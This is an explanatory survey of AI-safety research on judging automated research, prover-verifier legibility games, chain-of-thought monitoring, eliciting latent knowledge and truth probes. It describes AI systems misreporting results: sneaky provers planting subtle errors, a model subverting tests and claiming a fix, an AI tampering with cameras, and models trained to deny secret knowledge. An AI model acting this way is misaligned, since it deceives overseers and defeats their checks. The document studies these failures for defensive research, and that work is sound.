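AI-written research has the weakest safeguards of these kinds of work, but some of it produces a number that others can check. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the LessWrong writer frmsaul (2026) suggests delegating such "number-go-up tasks" even to AI systems that people don't fully trust. One such task is making a model harder to trick into ignoring its safety training.

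Models are already good at research where a reader can see that a score improved without following the model's reasoning. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed AI research problems and asked them to design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

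But people still have to choose which number is worth raising, and some questions can't be answered with a number, such as whether a safety method will keep working on much more capable models. In that kind of research, the closest substitute for an answer key is often other researchers' opinions. For example, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals, using conference reviewers' scores as labels.

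In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the one in each pair that a researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

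Even the 60% score is only just distinguishable from guessing. A model choosing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests of this size, and the real uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs share only 50 proposals. All the other frontier models the team tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, and the weakest got about 41%.

Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the original question, which they often did even though Baig and colleagues had told them not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

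The human judgments used as the standard have weaknesses too. A reader commenting on the *TASTE* post worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time would settle only some of their disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 32% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or didn't know of earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, or different views of what makes a project valuable. Better step-by-step checking would do little to resolve this second group, because such disagreements can arise without either researcher making a mistake.

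### Ninety-six versions of one benchmark

Research can also go wrong when every choice in it is reasonable. TASTE is a good example because Baig and colleagues describe their choices openly. They had to decide which of the researchers' judgements to use as the answer key. The table shows how often each selection of judgements agreed with the researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

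| Judgements kept | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |
| Final benchmark | 77% |

The first five rows compare proposals written for the same question. The 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons, so the team also compared proposals written for different questions. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. The team then limited each proposal to ten pairs, which it calls a judgement call, and was left with 92 pairs.

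Each of these decisions is easy to defend, but so are the alternatives. An answer key that experts don't agree with can't measure much, and one proposal shouldn't dominate a test. But the same scores could produce 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 96 possible benchmarks, because someone could use any of four confidence filters, take scores from before or after discussion, require a two-point gap or not, compare proposals within questions, across them or both, and limit repeats or not. The best model is 17 points behind human experts with the published filters, but with the loosest ones, the experts agree about as often as coin flips would, and a reader might conclude that models judge research as well as people do.

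Suppose that an AI system ran all 96 analyses, reported the one that best suited its conclusion and gave a sensible reason for every choice. A reviewer who checked the paper step by step would approve every step, even though the result could easily be spurious. If a useless safety method has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. The chance would be lower for analyses of the same data, because they overlap, but still well above 5%.

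Scientists in other fields reduce this problem by choosing their analysis before they see the data, or by reporting every reasonable version. Debate might also help, since an opponent with access to the data would only have to show the judge a plausible alternative analysis that reverses the result. That is usually easier than finding a well-hidden flaw. Debate wouldn't settle which analysis is better, though, and that could again depend on judgement.

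Baig and colleagues cite no work on AI debate. A search of their reference list for the word "debates" finds only a 2018 study of discussion in human groups, and they link their own discussion stage to methods for combining expert opinion that date back to the 1960s. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) on the difficulty of evaluating safety research, which is the problem that TASTE measures. Two debate researchers, Irving and Pfau, wrote that paper with two colleagues and so helped to state the problem, but the test itself shows no visible influence from debate.

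## Training models to write answers that can be checked

Reviewers would have an easier job if AI systems learned to write more legible arguments. Researchers use "legibility" to mean how easily a person or weaker model can tell from the reasoning given whether an answer is correct. The main way to train for it is the prover-verifier game, in which a strong model learns to write solutions that a much weaker model can assess. Like debate, the game comes from complexity theory, but its judge sees only one side of the argument at a time.

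### Why the verifier should commit first

In interactive proofs, theorists design the procedure that a weak verifier uses to check an untrusted prover's claims. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) instead trained two neural networks to find such a procedure by playing a game about yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for correct answers, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier says "yes", even if that is wrong. Their rewards therefore align when the correct answer is "yes" and conflict when it is "no".

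The outcome depends on which network commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier can learn to interpret whatever messages the prover sends, and it can be right at least half the time if half the true answers are "yes". The prover then does best by sending messages that carry no information, which Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, it does best with a rule that accepts good proofs (completeness) and can't be fooled by bad ones (soundness). Anil and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this version is complete and sound, as long as the verifier is capable of following some rule that is.

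In one experiment, each image contained a small plus sign in one of two colours, and the verifier had to determine whether the plus was the target colour. The verifier could see only part of the image, and the prover chose which part. When the plus was the other colour, the prover learned to choose the patch that looked most like a plus in the target colour.

The verifier could have reached high accuracy during training by recognising some pattern in that particular prover's messages, without checking anything. To test for this, the team froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover's messages against it. The verifier still rejected nearly all false claims, while another verifier, trained with a prover that always tried to help, rejected none.

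The prover-verifier game seems to be related to debate but not derived from it. Anil and colleagues traced their game to interactive proofs and discussed debate as related work. Irving and colleagues had hoped that opposition between debaters would itself make answers reliable, whereas Anil and colleagues wanted to discover new ways of proving things. They considered Barnes and Christiano's experiments with human debaters closer to their own aim.

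Other researchers kept the verifier fixed and trained only the prover. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) describes a small language model that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. After ordinary training it was almost always right but could not prove its answers to a simple checking algorithm. Training on transcripts of proofs raised its success rate at proving answers to 60.3%, and annotating the transcripts raised it to 96.7%. This approach requires someone to write the checking algorithm, so it doesn't extend to ordinary prose.

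### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) extended the game to prose in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using grade-school word problems with known answers. Both players were from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiments the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. A single model played both a helpful and a sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. The helpful prover had to explain a solution in detail, and the sneaky prover also had to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer.

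Each round of training went as follows:

1. The researchers gathered equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, and the verifier learned to score the correct ones higher. In the first round, the errors were ordinary mistakes by the untrained prover.
2. The prover received different problems and a randomly chosen role. It wrote several solutions to each problem, and the verifier scored them.
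3. Reinforcement learning strengthened helpful solutions that were correct and convincing, and sneaky solutions that were wrong and convincing.
4. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, including those that had fooled it. They then reset both models to their original weights and began the next round.

The exact reward compares each solution with the others in its batch. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for that batch. The prover's reward is

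- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, wrong for the sneaky one);
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role;
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and −2. The average is 0.5, so the first solution gets a reward of 2.5 if it is correct and −2.5 if it is wrong. The last two score below average, so they get −1 each, even if they are correct. Being correct therefore raises the prover's reward only if the solution also convinces the verifier.

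Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty to any solution whose correctness didn't match its role, and otherwise equalled the verifier's score. This worked less well, apparently because the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles. A very small classifier could easily tell them apart, so the verifier could presumably do well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. With the earlier reward, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

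OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example of how the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In a word problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, its multiplication was correct, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75.

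The rewards for both roles depend on knowing the right answer, so this form of the game can't supervise a model on questions that nobody can answer. Debate was meant to work on those questions. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on problems with known answers would also write clearly about other problems, but they did not test this.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, the team trained the same model with a reward only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but it wrote longer solutions and began solving each problem in several ways. Its later solutions were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right.

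The team then asked 75 paid workers to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each. The workers saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and never learned whether their judgements were right. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. They also judged the highly optimised solutions more slowly. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

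The game reversed this decline. Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged those of the original model, which had been trained on human-written derivations. The helpful prover also solved many more problems than the original model, though its improvement was about half of what training for correctness alone had produced.

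No person had rated the solutions for clarity during training, so what the prover learned from a small model had carried over to human readers. Kirchner and colleagues found this surprising. It is the study's most important result for oversight, but the readers were making quick judgements about arithmetic that most adults could do themselves in a few minutes. The comparison with correctness-only training also depends on when that training stops. Stopping earlier would have produced a model that was less accurate but easier to read, and the team knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

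A second human study, an earlier pilot, is much weaker, as the researchers warned. It provides the only human evidence that sneaky solutions became harder to catch. Its ten participants had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so any change between rounds might reflect practice or fatigue. Practice would have hidden some of the effect and fatigue would have exaggerated it, so we can't tell which way the result is biased. The paper's abstract states the finding without this caveat. GPT-4's ratings of short passages from the sneaky solutions offer some indirect support. The average passage was rated sounder in later rounds, while the worst passage in each solution still scored very low, which suggests that the flaws were becoming more isolated.

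### Verifiers that are too weak or too strong

Training went similarly with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by computing power. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable, and the prover wrote long strings of empty phrases. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover turned the ages into dollars and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

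When the verifier was as large as the prover, training failed in a different way. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow, and the verifier did not get better at resisting deception from round to round. The human judgements of this version came from the flawed pilot, but the published sample solutions are also poor.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They didn't tune the training settings separately for each size, so poor settings may also explain why some sizes didn't work. Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The team tested this by training new sneaky provers against the verifiers, using three different rewards. After the first round, no attack on verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size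 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. Two kinds of attack on verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size kept working until the fourth round after the first.

These results complicate the plan to use a small model as a stand-in for human readers. The right verifier size may change as provers improve, and developers would need good human studies to notice when the stand-in had stopped working.

### The legibility tax and a separate translator

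The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses by learning to be checkable as well as correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, interpret Kirchner and colleagues' results as showing a tax of about 20 percentage points, with roughly 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Process supervision had a negative tax in mathematics, meaning that it increased accuracy, but developers who use the prover-verifier game have to give up some accuracy.

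Part of the problem may be that the model works out its answer in the same text the reader uses to check that answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn the rough work into a clear justification, and Kim and Lee built such a system.

They first trained a solver for correctness alone and froze it. A translator then learned to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a smaller verifier rated as convincing, while keeping the same final answer. In its sneaky role, the translator was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as in the original game.

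On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. A single prover trained with a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' was right 22.3% of the time. All these systems started from Llama 2, an open model from 2023 that scored 9.6% without further training.

The small gap between solver and translator is not very impressive, because the translator only had to copy the final answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Showing that its solutions are easier to check is harder, and Kim and Lee ran no human tests. They did report that the solutions generally became shorter and better organised, and that the second sneaky translator needed more training than the first to fool the verifier.

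The 22.3% baseline may also exaggerate the tax because the single prover could not reason privately before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor accuracy. If so, letting the prover reason privately first might recover much of the lost accuracy without a separate translator.

Translation is also risky when the solver is wrong, because the translator must then defend the wrong answer. In Kim and Lee's proof, this is the same job the sneaky translator does. A reader would rely on the verifier to catch a well-written mistake.

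### Checkable, faithful and monitorable

Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's final answer. Most other researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes how the model actually reached its answer. A translator could discard all the solver's reasoning, write an unrelated proof and still meet Kim and Lee's definition. This does no harm for a mathematics problem, because the reader wants to know whether the answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues likewise define legibility without regard to how the prover reasoned.

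Monitoring has a different purpose, which is to detect misbehaviour. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and a monitor can read it for signs of misconduct. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether it will cheat. They give the example of a coding task that a model can pass only by subverting the tests. One chain of thought discusses tricking the tests by changing how the program measures time, and describes this as arguably cheating. Another mentions nothing improper, though the model subverts the tests and tells the user that it has fixed the problem.

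The first chain is monitorable because it reveals the cheating. It might still be unfaithful, for example by leaving out some of what led the model to cheat. It also doesn't make the code checkable, since a reader learns that the model may have cheated but gets no proof that any particular program works. A translator's proof could be checkable without being monitorable, if every step were easy to verify but none showed what the solver had been trying to do.

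Monitorability also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues point out that even a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't process French. They score monitorability by multiplying the rate at which the monitor detects a property when it is present by the rate at which it correctly reports that the property is absent. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that always reports the property scores zero.

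Training a chain of thought to be checkable could make it less useful for monitoring. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that current models must use the chain as working memory on hard enough tasks, because a long series of dependent steps can't fit into the computation behind a single word. Ordinary reasoning training rewards only the final result, so signs of bad intent can appear in the chain. If developers also reward the chain for looking good, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Supervising the steps might also make the reasoning safer, so Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such rewards, but they want the trade-off studied.

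Kirchner and colleagues had raised the same danger in 2024, warning that any pressure on the chain of thought might lead a model to hide its intentions. They gave this as a reason to train a translator instead. Developers could then leave the solver's chain of thought alone for the monitor and give the reader the translated proof.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that another model might translate an AI system's reasoning into text that a monitor can use. The idea resembles Kim and Lee's, but a translator for monitoring would have to preserve any evidence of bad intent. Checking that a translation keeps the final answer would not show whether it also keeps that evidence, so Kim and Lee's translations would be poorly suited to monitoring.

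### Does research on monitoring draw on these games?

Chain-of-thought monitoring has become much more prominent than prover-verifier games. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues call it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. There is little evidence that monitoring grew out of prover-verifier games or debate. Korbak and colleagues' paper has 41 authors, including Irving, Barnes and Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, but it cites neither the 2018 papers on debate and amplification nor the main studies of prover-verifier games. It does cite the DeepMind and OpenAI studies of process supervision, as examples of training that might affect the chain of thought.

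Research on chain-of-thought monitorability shares some terms with research on prover-verifier games, but the two are less closely connected than those terms suggest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) also measures "legibility", which it defines as whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, even if the reasoning is confused or wrong. In one of its examples, a model reasons correctly in German about an English question, and gets zero for legibility but full marks for including the necessary steps. The paper cites no work on prover-verifier games. Guan and colleagues' "monitorability tax" also differs from the legibility tax in prover-verifier games. Developers can often make a system more monitorable by running a smaller model that reasons for longer, but this takes more computation and may slightly reduce capability.

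The clearest link is *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), which explicitly extends Kirchner and colleagues' work to the reasoning that models write before answering. This is middle-grade evidence of influence from prover-verifier games. Debate contributed less directly, since Kirchner and colleagues cited both 2018 papers and compared their set-up to a one-turn debate but took their training method from Anil and colleagues.

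Roytburg and colleagues gave a weak model the first part of a stronger model's chain of reasoning and had it finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts. A chain scores well if the weak model often answers correctly across all these lengths. In about 84,000 chains from 12 open models, the more accurate models tended to score lower (correlation −0.39). One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the most useful chains and was also among the most accurate.

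The choice of definition can change which models look legible. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model in this comparison, came 11th of 12 for usefulness to weaker models, but Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for including the necessary steps. The two teams used different sets of problems, which may explain part of the difference. Emmons and colleagues also graded with a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they note that a grader's ability affects which steps it counts as necessary. A small model may need steps that a strong grader counts as unnecessary.

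Studies also differ on whether training for correct answers harms the chain of thought. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training for correctness lowered legibility by 2.1 points, measured with Emmons and colleagues' method, while training for faithfulness raised it by 1.5. Kirchner and colleagues' result was in the same direction. But Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at the largest scale they examined did not materially reduce monitorability, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Both findings can be true because a long, repetitive chain may be tiresome to read and still give a monitor more chances to notice cheating.

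Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning chains useful to weak models are also easier for weak monitors to verify in mathematics and logic, though less so when the reasoning depends on facts. But they dropped the sneaky prover and built their score only from chains that led to correct answers. A high score therefore shows that honest reasoning helps a weaker reader, but leaves open whether that reader would notice a deliberate flaw.

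## Eliciting latent knowledge

Legibility training improves only what a model writes down, and a model may leave out things it knows. After the debate experiments, Christiano turned to this problem under the name eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is what a model knows internally, whether or not it reports it.

### From arguments to learned representations

Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on obfuscated arguments distinguished step-by-step reasoning from generalising from data. Debate can check step-by-step reasoning, but generalising from data often yields knowledge that arguments can't bring out. Supervisors would therefore need either to restrict debate to arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or to have a reason to trust what a model has learned that doesn't depend on arguing for it case by case.

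They pointed to three ideas that might help. "Learning the prior" was a way to make a model's generalisation more trustworthy. "Ascription universality" was an attempt to define what a model knows, and "inaccessible information" linked that question to safety. An appendix already described the later problem of getting a model that recommends a plan to tell people what consequences it expects.

A year later, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this the central problem of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's new organisation. They explained that he had spent time studying obstacles to debate and amplification, and now thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if both methods worked. This is the strongest grade of evidence for influence, but Christiano was changing direction from methods he had helped to invent. The problem also has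 roots in work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers had long studied how to match the concepts in an AI system's model of the world to human ones. Christiano and colleagues gave them significant credit.

### The diamond in the vault

The ARC report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what a camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

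To predict that video correctly, the predictor must infer what happened to the camera, so it must contain information about the tampering. ARC wants to add a second output, the reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. A solution must leave the predictor about as fast and accurate as before, and the reporter must never give an answer when the predictor unambiguously knows a better one.

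Two very different reporters would pass the obvious form of training, which uses easy cases where a weak AI operates the vault and people can see everything that happens. One, the direct translator, finds the part of the predictor that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. The other, the human simulator, uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe.

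| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft visible on camera | No | No | No |
| Theft hidden by perfect tampering | No | Yes | None that people can trust |

The reporters differ only in the last row, for which people can't supply reliable labels. More data from the other rows doesn't help, since both reporters already fit it perfectly. Mistakes in the data favor the human simulator. If people mislabel one easy case in a thousand, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and fits every label, while the direct translator gives the correct answer, which doesn't match the label.

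Training might still happen to find the direct translator. ARC wanted a method that would work with any predictor, so its researchers played a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. A single coherent counterexample defeats the strategy, however unlikely that world is. The breaker usually assumes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a separate variable for what is at each point in the room.

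### First proposal: better-informed labels

The builder can look for training cases that the human simulator would get wrong. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool other people. The camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that someone might think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator labels this case, a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

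The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. Its answers match the operator's labels, but it still fails if the AI system later exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder then gives people AI assistants, trained by debate or amplification, that can teach them about transistors. ARC assumed for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work as well as possible. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling science would need. A future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK is allowed only a little more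 computation than training the original predictor takes, and within that limit the assistants might teach people only part of what the predictor knows. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed person the assistants could produce within the limit. It would pass every test but miss any tampering that relied on knowledge the assistants hadn't taught.

ARC therefore judged that debate and amplification "still don't address ELK", even if researchers overcome every other objection to them.

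### Second proposal: penalise late information

Other strategies keep the same labels and examine how the reporter reaches its answer. A human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, whereas a direct translator can use earlier results. The builder therefore penalises the reporter for how much computation the predictor did to produce the values the reporter reads, and also for the reporter's own computation.

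Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and long afterwards the screen rips. The penalty favours the direct translator because it can output "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft succeeds, whereas the human simulator can't output an answer until the predictor has computed whether viewers will see the rip.

But the predictor can sometimes compute what people will believe before it computes what is true. Suppose a very competent thief first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will go ahead only if nobody can detect the theft. The predictor can then establish that no viewer will think the diamond was stolen before it has computed whether the thief takes it. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It would finish before the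 direct translator and give the wrong answer. If this shortcut ever saves computation during training, the penalty favours the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

These counterexamples show that a strategy could fail, but not how often it would. ARC was more permissive about emergencies, advising developers to train many reporters with different penalties, improve the labels as far as they can with debate and amplification, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter indicates tampering. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the worst-case problem has a solution, and a 25% chance of major progress on it within a year.

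### A contest with 197 entries

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for strategies that survived every counterexample it had published. It received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*, and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for a sufficiently promising new idea.

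Sam Marks's winning proposal was to require reporters to be continuous. For example, a thief might raise a fake screen in one second, then in half a second on the next theft, then in a quarter, until on the tenth theft the screen goes up between two camera frames. What happens in the tenth theft is almost the same as in the ninth, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps whenever the predictor's internal state has barely changed. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the internal state but greatly changes what it describes, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

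The number of entries is weak evidence that the idea spread on its merits, because ARC offered prize money. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mostly a way to find people to hire. ARC also found that most entries explored approaches it had already considered. But the contest brought in researchers from elsewhere, including Vikrant Varma, who won a prize with two others and later co-wrote an influential critique of truth probes.

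### A simple fact without a simple argument

Debate can't settle whether a diamond is in a room, even though the question is easy to understand and one debater could tell the judge that the camera is showing a fake.

ARC restricted itself to eliciting simple facts of this kind, which it called narrow elicitation. For example, if someone secretly replaces your chair with an identical one, a reporter that says it is the same chair and nothing has happened to it is unambiguously wrong. The reporter doesn't have to explain how the swap worked, and may say only that something beyond human understanding happened. ARC thought such limited answers might be enough for safety, since people who know they are safe can postpone harder questions.

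A simple fact can be hard to justify. If there is a short trail of evidence that the camera is showing a fake, debate can use it. In the hard case, the debater's only evidence is that the predictor's internal model implies a theft. To convince the judge, the debater would have to show that this model describes reality and which part of it represents the diamond. There may be no short argument for the model beyond its record of good predictions. The facts ELK is meant to elicit can therefore be as hard to defend as anything in the obfuscated arguments problem. A direct translator would report the fact without defending it, so people would need some other reason to trust the reporter.

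### Explanations for why a reporter is consistent

ARC looked for that reason in how the reporter and predictor work together. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven, and both kinds of reporter give answers that fit this expectation. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor represents the diamond as staying put. For example, two of the predictor's artificial neurons might stand for the diamond's presence at the two times, with a strong connection between them. The human simulator's answers fit because it searches for a story that people would find consistent. If researchers could state precisely why a set of answers is consistent, they could train for reporters whose consistency comes from the predictor.

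In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was most excited about this approach, though it admitted that it could not yet say what a "reason" was. Its next paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, took up an open problem that ARC described as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Suppose the diamond is present in 90% of cases at minute ten and 90% at minute eleven. Treating the two as independent gives an 81% chance of it being present both times. If the real figure is close to 90%, an explanation has to account for the difference of about nine points, and the connection between the two neurons would do so. Such explanations are called heuristic because they support an estimate without proving it, and a later argument can revise them.

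This work addresses the original worst-case problem, unlike most of what followed from the ELK report. It is also the furthest from producing a method that anyone could apply to a large model.

### Probes for truth

A language model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a pattern in these numbers that separates true statements from false ones, without telling their method which statements were true. For a question such as whether cats are mammals, they gave the model one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". They subtracted the average activations of each group, to remove the difference between the two words themselves. A probe, which is a small formula fitted to the activations, then assigned each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for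 "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". They fitted the probe by minimising the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of one half.

The team tested this method, contrast-consistent search, on six models and ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the test sets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe fitted with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised probe missed a good deal of what the activations contained.

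A second test is closer to ELK. The researchers began each prompt with several wrongly answered questions to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models, but it lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the information was still in the model when its answers got worse.

Burns and colleagues cite both the ELK report and the 2018 amplification paper, and they work on the problem ARC posed. They don't solve its worst case, because a person's beliefs are also consistent. Someone who thinks the diamond is safe also thinks the statement "the diamond is gone" is false, so a probe for human belief could satisfy the formula just as well as a probe for truth.

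In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved more generally that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can get a perfect score. For example, let h be 1 if the question contains an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the formula zero, which is a perfect score. The theorem shows only that such probes can exist, so the Google DeepMind team also checked which ones the method finds in practice.

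The researchers used film reviews that the model Chinchilla had to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them identified the random word every time. In the next experiment, each prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. When the researchers described Alice's general outlook without stating her opinion in each case, almost half of the probes still learned to predict her opinion.

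The Alice experiment is a small version of the human simulator problem, since the probe reports what somebody believes instead of what is true. Farquhar and colleagues expected more sophisticated methods to confuse the two as well. However, their prompts made Alice hard to ignore by calling her an expert whose answers everyone copies. A model trained to follow instructions gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

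### Models with planted secrets

EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* adopted ARC's account of the problem and built on the work of Burns and colleagues. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Belrose and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes could recover the correct answers from the models' activations even when the outputs were wrong.

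In 2025 researchers moved from studying models that give wrong answers to studying models that withhold information. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The team recovered it by prompting the model and by examining its activations.

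A larger study followed in October. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One family answered as if the user were female but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model finish it, were the most effective in every setting. They require no access to the model's internals.

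That is encouraging for anyone who has to audit a model today, but these tests are very different from ARC's vault scenario. A model that completes a sentence with its secret already has the secret in human words. The researchers also chose the secrets, so they could tell when the auditor was right. In ARC's worst case, the model's concepts may not match any human ones, and nobody knows the correct answers to check against.

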